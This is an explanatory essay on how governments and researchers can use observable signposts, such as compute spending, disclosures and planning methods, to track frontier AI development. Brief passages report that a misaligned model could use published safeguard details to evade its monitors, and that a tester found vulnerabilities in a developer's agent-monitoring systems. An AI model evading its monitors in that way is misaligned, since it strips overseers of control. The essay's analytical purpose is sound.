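# Observable indicators for tracking AI development when key facts are private

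## What AI developers keep private and what outsiders can see

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. These companies know how large their training runs are, what their newest models can do before anyone else has tried them, and how much they spend on safety. Governments, researchers and investors mostly do not know these things, but they still have to judge where the technology is heading. They therefore rely on indicators, which are observable quantities or events that help them judge what they cannot observe directly. For example, the value of a company's signed chip contracts is an indicator of how large its next models will be.

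The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of the information outsiders lack. It was written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report divides the making of a model into stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release. How much the public can see varies considerably between stages.

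### From the chip order to the release

Before any of those stages, someone has to buy or rent chips. Compute is the computation these chips perform to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In an invented but roughly realistic example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Journalists and accountants also use "compute" to mean the hardware or the money spent on it.

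Most frontier developers are either private companies or parts of much larger ones, and neither kind normally has to publish what the chips behind its models cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became an exception in October 2026, when it published a prospectus (in the US, a Form S-1) to sell shares. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion serving customers, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the compute went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic also named its suppliers and disclosed the size of its deals with them, such as about $161.2 billion in rent to Broadcom for Google-designed chips. It gave no breakdown by chip type, no figure in gigawatts and no account of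 how it divides compute between training and serving. Because the company runs all its compute as one shared pool, a reader cannot work out from these totals what any single model cost.

Some of this had come out earlier through other sources. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which tried to reconstruct the company's accounts while its filing was still confidential, cited a reported contract worth $1.25 billion a month that had appeared in the filing of SpaceX, the supplier. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, and according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, it has delayed its own listing until next year. But its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the Financial Times verified them, and that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft.

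Once the chips are running, the developer begins pre-training, in which a model builds up general knowledge by processing billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A training run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The public usually learns little about the run, and only later. Most developers publish a system card with each model, which describes its tests, risks and safeguards and may include some basic facts about training. Bengio and colleagues write that companies usually limit what they disclose about the data and how they acquired and processed it. The FLOP count often stays private too, though outsiders can try to estimate it.

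Unlike in most sciences, almost no outsider who doubts an AI developer's result can repeat the experiment, because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from this stage and from extra compute at the time of use. They also describe post-training as labour-intensive but only moderately compute-intensive. If that still holds, a growing share of progress comes from the stage that outsiders can learn least about from chip contracts. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes progress even harder to track. If the developer sells only the small model, outsiders can infer only the minimum capability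 of the models it has.

Developers test a model throughout development and publish some of the results in its system card. They also know what safety problems came up and how the model did on tests they never published. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, lists pre-deployment testing among the areas where information is most lacking, along with data acquisition, safety and security practices, and effects after release.

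AI companies often use a model before their customers can. This is called internal deployment, and the term also covers models that are never released. For example, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and put the average gain in its staff's productivity at a factor of four. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes both statements but defines the term differently. It counts any model that does privileged work, such as writing training code, generating training data or running evaluations, even if the public can use the same model. The paper's reason is that a model with access to the training pipeline can do damage there in either case.

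Their list of what developers should disclose covers information that outsiders generally lack. It includes the share of a company's internal computing that goes to such models, how long the models work without a person steering them (seconds, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Developers do mention some of their practices publicly. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its researchers had used its coding system Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Such remarks show that a practice exists but not its scale.

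Once a model is released, outsiders can learn more about it, since anyone with an account can test it and compare it with others. But the company holds the records of how people use it, and Bengio and colleagues note that limited access to such data hinders independent study of how chatbots affect their users.

### Why companies withhold facts, and who needs them

Some of AI developers' reasons for secrecy are ordinary commercial ones. A company that published its data and methods would hand rivals the results of very expensive work, and Bengio and colleagues accept that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires limits on disclosure. Charnock and colleagues write that a competitor could infer a company's research strategy from how it divides compute between uses, and could learn of a product well before its launch from news of a fresh pre-training run. Disclosure might also speed up development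 across the industry. If one company revealed that it had moved much of its compute to internal research, others might feel that they had to follow.

Security is another reason to keep details private. Details of safeguards help people who want to get round them, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developer intended) could use published details to evade its monitors. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) also mentions safety, security and privacy as grounds for limited transparency, but as claims that developers may make.

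Companies also have less flattering reasons for secrecy. A company that has trained on copyrighted or unlicensed material has reason to keep quiet about its data, because such training invites lawsuits. Admitting that models work for long stretches without human review could attract regulators and bad press. Outsiders can't tell from a company's silence which reason lies behind it.

Charnock and colleagues argue that most of these concerns call for delaying disclosure or limiting its audience, with summaries for the public and details for regulators, or for auditors under non-disclosure agreements. They concede that this cannot fully protect a developer's reputation, since the regulator may dislike what it reads. The proposal looks sound for facts such as compute shares or which model descends from which. It is less likely to work for practices that could get a company sued or fined, because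 the company would especially want to keep those from the regulator.

Governments need these facts most urgently. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may lock in useless or harmful rules, while officials who wait may leave the public exposed. When companies keep facts private, officials have to wait longer for evidence. Researchers want to know about training data because it shapes a model's behaviour. Experiments have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, but an auditor who cannot see the data cannot tell whether a company has filtered it. Forecasters want to know whether companies are moving compute and staff towards internal use, which could be a sign that AI has begun to do the companies' own research.

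Investors need to know whether the spending will pay off, and of all these groups they have the strongest legal claim to an answer. Even so, a regulator received Anthropic's draft prospectus before they could read it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted the draft confidentially to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, nearly five months before the prospectus became public. "Private" information can therefore be unknown to everyone outside the company, or known outside it only to a regulator.

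### The evidence gaps in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues attribute the main gaps in knowledge about how companies develop frontier models to a lack of public information. Some developers are highly transparent, but the public and policymakers generally know little about how companies build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy the most advanced models. They know least about systems that companies use only internally, which at the leading companies include systems more capable than anything those companies sell.

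Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. These commitments are voluntary, and outsiders cannot tell how fully the companies keep them, what gets in the way, or how much the frameworks guide daily practice. Bengio and colleagues say this is because the frameworks are new, little information is public, and there are no standardised external audits. They cite one study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

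Even with full access to a company's files, outsiders would share the company's uncertainty about its models. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and test scores before release do not reliably predict its behaviour afterwards.

The *International AI Safety Report* covers evidence published before December 2025, and the rules have changed slightly since then. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice calls for developers to describe how they have used their models. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what a company should disclose about its internal deployments or what it should make public, and there is no standard procedure for reporting on them.

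### Where outside knowledge comes from

Outsiders learn about an AI developer from traces it cannot easily hide, from statements it chooses to make, and from other people who run their own tests or use the law to force disclosure.

Traces are by-products of doing business. A large data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and it is visible from orbit. A chip lease appears in the accounts of two companies. Such evidence is useful because the developer did not produce it for an audience, but it often bears only indirectly on the question and it goes out of date. The SpaceX contract was reported at $1.25 billion a month when it became public, but Anthropic's prospectus later put its deal with SpaceXAI at about $3.1 billion a month once the supplier delivers in full. Anyone still using the earlier figure in October would have been too low by a factor of about two and a half.

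Developers' public statements are much closer to what people want to know than satellite images are. No satellite image could show that a model had quadrupled its users' productivity. But the developer chooses what to disclose, how to word it and when, and the productivity figure comes from its own measurements.

Outside testing removes part of that problem. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have had access to versions of safety classifiers that the public never saw. In both cases, which Charnock and colleagues report, the testers depended on access that the developer had granted.

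The law can force companies to disclose information without their consent, but only the information it covers. Securities law requires financial disclosures, so Anthropic's prospectus reports its compute spending but gives no FLOP count. The company also controls the tone of what it discloses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

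Leaks do not fit neatly into any of these classes, but it seems best to treat a leaked document like others of its kind. OpenAI's leaked accounts had passed an audit, which makes them much more credible, but the public is relying on a journalist and a newspaper to have reported them accurately.

A company's later disclosures can be used to check outsiders' estimates. Anthropic's first public filing left the total of its purchase commitments blank, so Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782–807 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that an amended filing of 2 November put the total at about $895.4 billion, which means the estimate was within about 13 per cent. The two totals do not cover quite the same things, because Tom's Hardware included some estimates and optional amounts and left out deals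 that the filing mentioned but did not describe.

### Signposts and triggers

A number like that is more useful when someone has decided beforehand what it would mean. Planners do this by comparing scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures, without treating any one as a prediction. A signpost is an indicator they choose in advance because its value would differ between scenarios. Suppose that in one scenario AI systems take over much of AI research, and in another AI remains chiefly a product for sale. The share of a company's compute that serves customers might then be a signpost, falling in the first and rising in the second. For Anthropic, Tom's Hardware puts that share at no more than 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 and no more than 27 per cent a year later. These figures seem to support the first scenario, but the remaining compute includes both internal use and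 ordinary training runs, and the training runs could grow in either scenario.

A trigger is the value of a signpost at which a planned reassessment or action begins. The safety frameworks contain several, written as "if-then" commitments. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, the developer tightens its security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time if tests find that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed such a threshold. The developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, and outsiders learn that the trigger has been reached when the company tells them.

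## How planners choose signposts and weigh what they show

Outsiders can choose their own signposts and set their own triggers rather than wait for a developer to announce that its model has reached a threshold. Army planners, intelligence analysts and flood engineers have worked out ways to do this because they too had to act on facts they could not observe directly.

### From army plans to flood defences

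The planning literature takes the term "signpost" from Assumption-Based Planning, a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which works badly when those trends change. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start instead with the assumptions behind an existing plan and identify those that could plausibly fail within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts, shaping actions that try to control whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions that prepare the organisation in case it does. Dewar's later book of the same title gives the example of a dinner that depends on warm weather. A morning forecast of rain that evening is a signpost that this assumption may fail, and the host can then postpone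 the dinner or move it indoors.

To find out what might change, the RAND team asked 16 experts, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. Before guessing what the Army now did, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, showed what they thought the Army's role depended on.

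Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". By "clearly" they mean that the sign must be both unambiguous and genuine. If the United Nations stepped in to stop a conflict, the sign would be genuine, since nobody would have reason to fake it, but it would be ambiguous. Even if the UN stepped into the next seven conflicts, they write, that would not prove it had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A military opponent's messages, on the other hand, may be unambiguous but false. The team therefore prefers signposts that are hard to misrepresent. The same caution applies to what AI developers choose to disclose.

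Intelligence analysts use a similar technique, which the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* calls "indicators or signposts of change". The primer is a guide to structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and less prone to bias. In this technique, analysts list observable events in advance and review the list periodically, which makes it harder for them to explain away an inconvenient event.

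Civil planners, particularly in water management, later built signposts into adaptive policies. An adaptive policy consists of a few actions to take now and others to take only if conditions change, with a trigger attached to each signpost. In a version called adaptive policy pathways, planners draw possible sequences of actions as routes on a map. Each action eventually stops meeting the policy's goals, and planners then have to switch to another.

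### Working from a decision to a trigger

Suppose, as an invented example, that a government may one day need a unit of specialists who can test AI systems inside the companies that build them, and that the unit would take two years to fund and recruit. The government must decide when to start. That depends mainly on how soon AI systems will do most AI research, which is uncertain. In the fast scenario this happens at the start of 2030, and in the slow one not before 2040.

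The planners now list what they would expect to see in each scenario over the next year or so, and keep whatever differs.

| Observation | Fast scenario | Slow scenario | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' spending on chips | Rises steeply | Rises steeply | Drop |
| Executives' claims that AI speeds up their research | Frequent | Frequent | Drop |
| Share of a developer's compute that serves customers | Falls | Steady or rising | Keep |
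| Share of research decisions that no person reviews | Rises | Stays low | Private, so find a substitute |

Spending on chips can't help with this decision if it rises steeply in both scenarios. The share of compute used to serve customers is more useful, but ordinary training runs make it harder to interpret, as they do in Anthropic's figures.

Next the planners set a trigger, say a customer share below 15 per cent in two successive half-years, and check that it could be met early enough to act on. In the fast scenario the government needs its unit at the start of 2030, so it must decide by the start of 2028. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, call the last safe date for a decision a decision node, and the moment when the existing policy stops working an adaptation tipping point. The time between them is the lead time of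 the response. Publication delays shorten the warning further. If companies publish accounts every half-year, the figures for late 2027 will come out after the decision is due, so the last useful ones will cover the first half of that year. A signpost that changes only in 2029 would be too late for this decision, however clear it was.

Sometimes no signpost can give enough warning, and Dewar and colleagues offer a short test for such cases. They first ask whether there will be any warning that an assumption is failing. If so, they ask whether it will leave enough time to respond. If not, they ask whether the organisation could respond quickly enough after the failure. The organisation can wait if the answer to this second question is yes, and should consider acting now if it is no. In the example, if nothing observable would reliably change before 2028, the government should consider building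 its unit without waiting for a sign.

Planners can gain time by watching the causes of a change instead of the change itself. Dewar and colleagues retell a case from a book by Peter Schwartz. Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The investment assumed that gas prices would hold, but they could fall if relations with the Soviet Union improved and Europeans dropped their informal agreement to buy no more than 35 per cent of their gas and oil from it. Shell's planners therefore looked for people who might lead a Soviet reform movement, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The case illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it works, because Schwartz gives no details of what Shell did in response,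 and planners whose lists turned out wrong have less reason to publish them.

### What makes a signpost informative

Most planners had chosen signposts by expert judgement, without a systematic way to tell good ones from bad. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019) proposed criteria for this in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*. They distinguish a signpost's parameter, the quantity a planner wants to track, from the estimate of it that the planner computes from data. One such parameter is the size of the flood that a river reaches once in ten years. Planners can't read this off a gauge, but they can estimate it by taking the 90th percentile of 30 years of annual peaks.

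How much a signpost can reveal then depends on two links:

informativeness = relevance × observability

Relevance is how closely the parameter tracks the critical uncertainty, meaning the unknown condition on which the policy's success depends. Observability is how well the estimate pins down the parameter. The multiplication sign is shorthand for a calculation with probabilities. If λ is the critical uncertainty, δ the parameter and d the estimate, then

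P(λ | d) = ∫ P(λ | δ) · P(δ | d) dδ

To apply the formula, the planner takes each value that the parameter might have, works out what it would imply about the uncertainty, and weights the result by how probable that value is given the data. Raso and colleagues get the first term by running a model of the system backwards, from effects to causes. The formula also shows that a signpost teaches the planner nothing unless it is related to the uncertainty and can be measured with some precision.

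Observability has two parts: accuracy, which is freedom from systematic error, and precision, which is freedom from random noise. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is precise but inaccurate. Averaging more readings reduces noise but not a constant error, and it can make the estimate less accurate if the quantity is changing. An average over 30 years is steadier than one over ten, but it includes more years from before the change, so it lags further behind the current value.

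The most relevant signposts also tend to be harder to observe. A city with levees might care most about once-in-a-century floods, but planners would have to wait far too long to observe a change in them. For AI, developers' own productivity figures are more relevant than satellite images of data centres but harder to observe.

A set of signposts as a whole should also be complete, meaning it tracks every uncertainty that could make the policy fail, and parsimonious, meaning it does so with as few signposts as possible. One signpost can cover several uncertainties when they all call for the same response. For example, if either heavier rain or changes in land use would require higher levees, planners can watch the flow of the river. They need separate signposts when the responses differ. Some uncertainties matter only in combination, for instance when neither heavier rain nor more paved land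 would overwhelm the levees alone but both together would.

Using as few signposts as necessary saves effort. More importantly, according to Raso and colleagues, two signposts that depend strongly on each other create "an illusory sense of confirmation". If three newspapers print the same leaked memo, a reader has one piece of evidence but may feel that there are three. Raso and colleagues still allow for a few signposts beyond the minimum, because an extra one may reveal something that none of the planners' hypotheses can explain.

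### A test on the Niger River

To try out the criteria, Raso and colleagues imagined that planners in Niamey, the capital of Niger, had adopted an adaptive flood policy in 1985. The city's levees could hold a flow of 2,000 cubic metres a second, and the planners would accept a flood no more than once in 25 years. If the risk rose above that, they would raise the levees to hold 2,700. The researchers then tested the policy against the river's actual record up to 2013.

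In their model, the flood risk depends on μ, which sets the typical size of a year's highest flow, and σ, which sets how much it varies from year to year. The flow the river exceeds once in 25 years is about μ + 3.2σ, so the levees suffice as long as this stays below 2,000.

They compared two signposts, the average of the annual peaks over the past 15 years and the highest peak of the past 25. Both respond equally to μ. But if σ rises by 100, the expected average rises by only about 58, while the 25-year flood rises by 320. The average is therefore much less relevant to σ and would be incomplete as the only signpost. The maximum responds to both μ and σ but can't show which has changed, though this hardly matters when planners would raise the levees in either case. But the maximum depends on a single extreme year, so it is noisier, and its longer window makes it slower to reflect a change.

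In 1985 the average indicated with reasonable confidence that the levees were high enough, while the maximum was too noisy to settle the question. The average began to climb in 1997. Different combinations of μ and σ produce the same flood risk, so the average had a range of possible trigger values, and it passed the highest of them in 2012. The maximum stayed below its whole range of trigger values until 2010, then rose, and by 2012 had passed its trigger with sufficient confidence. Raso and colleagues conclude that both signposts detected the change, with the average as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation.

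This is a modest success. The early warning was a slow climb that began 15 years before anyone could be fairly sure what it meant. Raso and colleagues do not say how long it would have taken to raise the levees, so the test cannot show that the signal came in time. Both signposts also come from the same river record, so a few very wet years could have pushed up both. Their agreement in 2012 was partly the kind of confirmation that the researchers warn about.

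### Signposts in the Dutch Delta Programme

Even an informative signpost achieves nothing if the people responsible ignore it. Haasnoot and colleagues, who helped to design a monitoring system for flood and water policy in the Netherlands, therefore use five criteria, the last two of which concern people and institutions:

- Measurability: planners can observe the signpost and its critical value.
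- Timeliness: it changes early enough for them to prepare and carry out a response.
- Reliability: it rarely gives a false alarm and rarely misses a real change.
- Convincibility: users find it believable, because they trust the source and it fits with what else they know.
- Institutional connectivity: it fits the way the responsible bodies make their decisions, so that someone can act on it.

Planners also distinguish environment signposts from performance signposts. An environment signpost tracks an outside force that could make a policy fail, such as rising sea levels. A performance signpost tracks how well the policy is meeting its goals, for example by measuring flood damage. Environment signposts are closer to the source of a change, so they often shift earlier and with less noise. Officials tend to find performance signposts more convincing because they measure the harm the policy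 is meant to prevent. But by the time flood damage has clearly increased, it may be too late to build flood defenses.

The Delta Programme, which aims to keep the Netherlands safe from floods and supplied with fresh water, uses both kinds of signpost. It assigned ten experts, the Signal Group, to watch for change. The group began with the programme's main decisions and assumptions. One assumption is that the Rhine can bring no more than 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the country, because at higher flows it would flood in Germany first. The group then asked what could trigger the decisions or upset the assumptions, and which measurements would show it. For sea-level rise, the list includes projections for the Dutch coast as well as the global average, which is less noisy and should give an earlier signal. Performance signposts include how much sand the country needs each year to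 maintain its beaches and how often its storm-surge barriers close. The list also states who should collect the data and why the group chose each signpost, because reviewers had found the list hard to accept without the reasons.

Simulations showed that planners who tracked river flows instead of rainfall could detect climate change about a decade later. In a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100, half the simulated records revealed a statistically significant trend in summer drought between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flows would give a signal only around 2035 to 2045.

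The group's first work led to an early warning that sea levels might rise faster than the programme's scenarios assumed. The programme commissioned more research but did not speed up construction, which seems reasonable when the signal is weak and the defences are expensive. The group had not set numerical triggers, so any observed trend counted as a signal. Some of the people it consulted doubted that they needed such a system, because the programme already used scenarios and reviewed its plans every six years. Haasnoot and colleagues, one of whom worked for the programme's commissioner, were writing before the programme had put the full system to use, so their account is good evidence of how to design such a system but not of how well it works.

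### Weighing an observation

Once a sign appears, the planner has to decide how far to change their mind. Suppose they had given the fast scenario a probability of 0.3 and the slow one 0.7, and had judged that the sign would appear with probability 0.6 if the fast scenario were true and 0.2 if the slow one were. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3.

To update, the planner multiplies the odds by this ratio. The odds on the fast scenario start at 30 to 70 and become 90 to 70 after the sign appears, which is a probability of 90/160, or 56 per cent. Although the sign is three times as likely in the fast scenario, seeing it less than doubles that scenario's probability and doesn't prove it.

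A second sign of equal strength raises the probability to 79 per cent if it is independent of the first, meaning that within each scenario the first sign makes the second no more or less likely. If the second sign duplicates the first, the probability stays at 56 per cent, because the duplicate was certain to appear in either scenario once the first had. Many real cases fall in between. For example, if the second sign would follow the first with probability 0.9 in the fast scenario and 0.6 in the slow one, its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the probability rises to 66 per cent. These figures illustrate Raso and colleagues' warning about redundant signposts. Haasnoot and colleagues similarly recommend tracking several signposts but correcting for the correlation between them.

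The absence of a sign is evidence too. In the example, the sign would fail to appear with probability 0.4 in the fast scenario and 0.8 in the slow one, so its absence halves the odds of the fast scenario and lowers its probability to 18 per cent. People easily overlook this, since nothing has happened to prompt them to update. Someone who revises their view only when signs appear will drift towards the fast scenario whether or not it is true.

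Pherson Associates (2012), a consultancy that trains intelligence analysts, defines an indicator of some development as a set of observations that would very rarely occur together without it. This definition keeps the denominator of the likelihood ratio small, but the numerator matters too. An event with a 2 per cent chance of happening in the slow scenario and the same chance in the fast one fits the definition, but it doesn't help planners tell which scenario is true.

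Planners can make a similar mistake with statistical tests. A significance level of 5 per cent means that unchanging conditions would produce a trend strong enough to give a positive test only one time in 20. Haasnoot and colleagues misread it as a 95 per cent probability that conditions are changing. To calculate that probability, a planner also needs to know how often changing conditions would produce such a trend and how likely change seemed beforehand. If changing conditions would produce such a trend half the time and change seemed 30 per cent likely beforehand, the probability of change after a positive test would be 81 per cent.

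The arithmetic is exact, but the likelihoods usually come from judgement. If the sign in the first example had a 0.4 chance of appearing in the slow scenario instead of 0.2, it would raise the probability only to 39 per cent. Planners can guard against false precision by trying several values and checking whether their decision changes. Writing the likelihoods down before the sign appears also helps, because planners are then less tempted to adjust them.

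### False alarms and misses

To act on a probability, planners need a threshold. Lowering it causes more false alarms but fewer misses, so the right level depends on how much harm each would do. If F is the harm from acting unnecessarily and M is the harm from failing to act when necessary, acting is the better choice when the probability of the fast scenario is greater than F / (F + M).

For the government in the example, F might be the expense of a testing unit with nothing to do, and M the harm from having no unit when it is needed. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent and the first sign is enough, since it raises the probability to 56 per cent. If a miss would be three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 25 per cent and the government should act on its initial 30 per cent, before any sign has appeared. If a false alarm would be three times as bad, the threshold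 rises to 75 per cent and the government needs two independent signs. In that last case, a planner who double counted by taking a duplicate for a second sign would put the probability at 79 per cent and approve an action that the true figure, 56 per cent, doesn't justify.

Planners can match their response to the strength of a signal. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by significance level, calling those below 5 per cent strong, those from 5 to 15 per cent moderate, and those up to 25 per cent weak. A weak signal may be enough to start research or preparations, while a large and lasting investment normally requires a strong one. They make an exception for measures that take 20 or 30 years to complete, where planners may have to act on a weak signal if the possible harm is great enough.

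People's incentives can also shift the threshold, often without anyone deciding to. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) lists, among the barriers to early warning, analysts' reluctance to warn for fear of "crying wolf", being wrong, breaking the group's consensus or annoying their superiors. Agreeing on a trigger beforehand may partly counter these fears, because the analyst then only has to report that a value has passed the agreed line.

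### Whether the methods improve judgement

The probability theory behind these methods is sound, but that does not show that they improve people's judgment. Artner, Girven and Bruce looked for evidence on a wider family of methods, including lists of indicators, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. American intelligence agencies greatly increased their use of such techniques after their failure over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. In interviews in 2014, the RAND researchers found that none of the agencies was routinely measuring whether the techniques had improved their work.

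The earlier experiments they cite had mixed results. In a 2000 study of military analysts, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two trials and made little difference in the other. A 2004 experiment examined a technique in which analysts compare competing explanations and look for evidence against each. The technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. Studies of devil's advocacy found that it sometimes made people more confident in the view it was meant to challenge. Research in fields such as medicine and oil exploration gave more support for combining structured procedures with intuition, but little of it tested intelligence work.

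The researchers also ran a pilot review of 63 intelligence documents, of which 18 showed evidence of a structured technique and only three included a set of indicators. They judged that the documents using such techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the others, but warn that the sample was too small to support conclusions about intelligence work in general. The documents with structured techniques also mostly dealt with open questions about the future, which may lead an analyst to consider more outcomes whatever the method. The researchers did not check whose judgements had proved right.

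It found that, in one group of documents, most of those that offered alternative scenarios gave no concrete indicators of which was becoming more likely. It also found that indicators rest on historical precedents, which may not hold for something new. That weakness matters for AI because nobody has yet seen AI systems take over the research that produces them.

Some critics object more generally that scenario planning is a craft without a tested theory, and that its best-known successes, such as Shell's, are anecdotes that practitioners chose to tell. Dewar and colleagues partly agree. They write that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and that following a single plan over the years proves little unless a rival plan is followed alongside it. They propose judging a method by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test, because a method can make its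 users feel prepared without making them better at noticing change.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found, in two experiments he described in 2005, that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a standard guide to structured techniques, reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to lay out several futures that officials may have to face, rather than to make predictions.

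The reply is fair for scenarios, but it does not cover signposts. Calling an observation a signpost means claiming that it is more likely in one future than in another, and that claim can be right or wrong. Planners can test it against history, as Raso and colleagues did with the Niger, or record their probabilities in advance and score them later.

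## The signposts proposed for AI, and how they have performed

Few people who have proposed signposts for AI have tested them in either of these ways. Most have written scenarios without saying what evidence would distinguish one from another. Others have tied indicators to questions that experts disagree about, and one small group published a detailed forecast and then graded it.

### Slower and faster paths

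The simplest design compares a slow path with a fast one. On the slow path, AI keeps improving at tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, but improves much less at tasks that depend on judgement or on knowledge scattered around an organisation. Agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps) remain too unreliable to work unsupervised, and investors grow more cautious. On the fast path, the same training methods work for open-ended tasks, businesses give agents jobs lasting hours and then days, spending on data centres keeps multiplying, and important new techniques arrive about once a year.

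An outsider could watch for all of these signs, but some distinguish the two paths much better than others. Record scores in mathematics would appear on both paths. A model that could draw up a company's budget from the company's messy files would be better evidence for the fast path. The most important difference between the paths is how much AI speeds up AI research, which outsiders may not be able to see.

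Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, describe four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios differ most clearly in the work AI can do in 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems can do many tasks that take a person hours, but with a lot of human help. If it slows, they can do well-specified tasks that take a person hours or days. If it continues, they can do many professional tasks that take a person a month, and if it accelerates, they can pursue broad strategic goals and revise them when circumstances change. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the scenarios.

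Each scenario is also described using the OECD's nine capability indicators, which range from language to robotic intelligence. Each indicator is a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. These scales are probably too coarse to make good signposts, because a system can improve a great deal without moving up a level.

The uncertainties behind the scenarios are more useful to a planner. One is whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, teaches skills that carry over from checkable problems to other tasks. If it does, progress could continue at its recent pace. If not, AI might remain narrow. Another is whether developers can keep increasing training compute. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could reach 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, before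 power shortages begin to slow growth around 2030. If that estimate is right, a power shortage would come too late to help anyone choose between scenarios that end in 2030.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, designed to test policies against more than the speed of progress. It scores each one from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Progress slows in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", so tracking only the best models would not distinguish them. In Open Frontier, however, the models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with proprietary ones.

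The office advises policymakers to ask what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching, but it does not list signposts itself. Capability measures may not distinguish its five scenarios early enough, because capability could rise steeply in all of them until 2028. In both slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028, and in the two most disruptive ones AI reaches its decisive level from 2029. An official who must decide before 2028 would do better to watch for the causes that the scenarios mention, such as disrupted chip supplies or a shortage of specialised training data.

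Even the lowest capability score in the five British scenarios represents systems substantially better than those of 2026, so none of them matches the OECD scenario in which progress stalls. Further improvement in AI would count against that scenario, one of the OECD's four, but would not help to choose among the British ones.

In "Take-Off", the fastest British scenario, the public can use only systems about six months behind the best. Public test scores would therefore be most out of date in the scenario where officials had the least time to respond.

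The Department of Health and Social Care avoided the problem by narrowing its question. It assumed that AI would become highly capable and asked how the health system would deploy and govern it. As a result, the department no longer needs capability signposts, but it had to leave out both scenarios in which AI progress is slow.

### Signposts for disputed questions

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), starts from expert disagreements instead of scenarios. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Experts who look at the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, so the RAND team looked for cruxes, which are factual questions whose answers lead to different forecasts.

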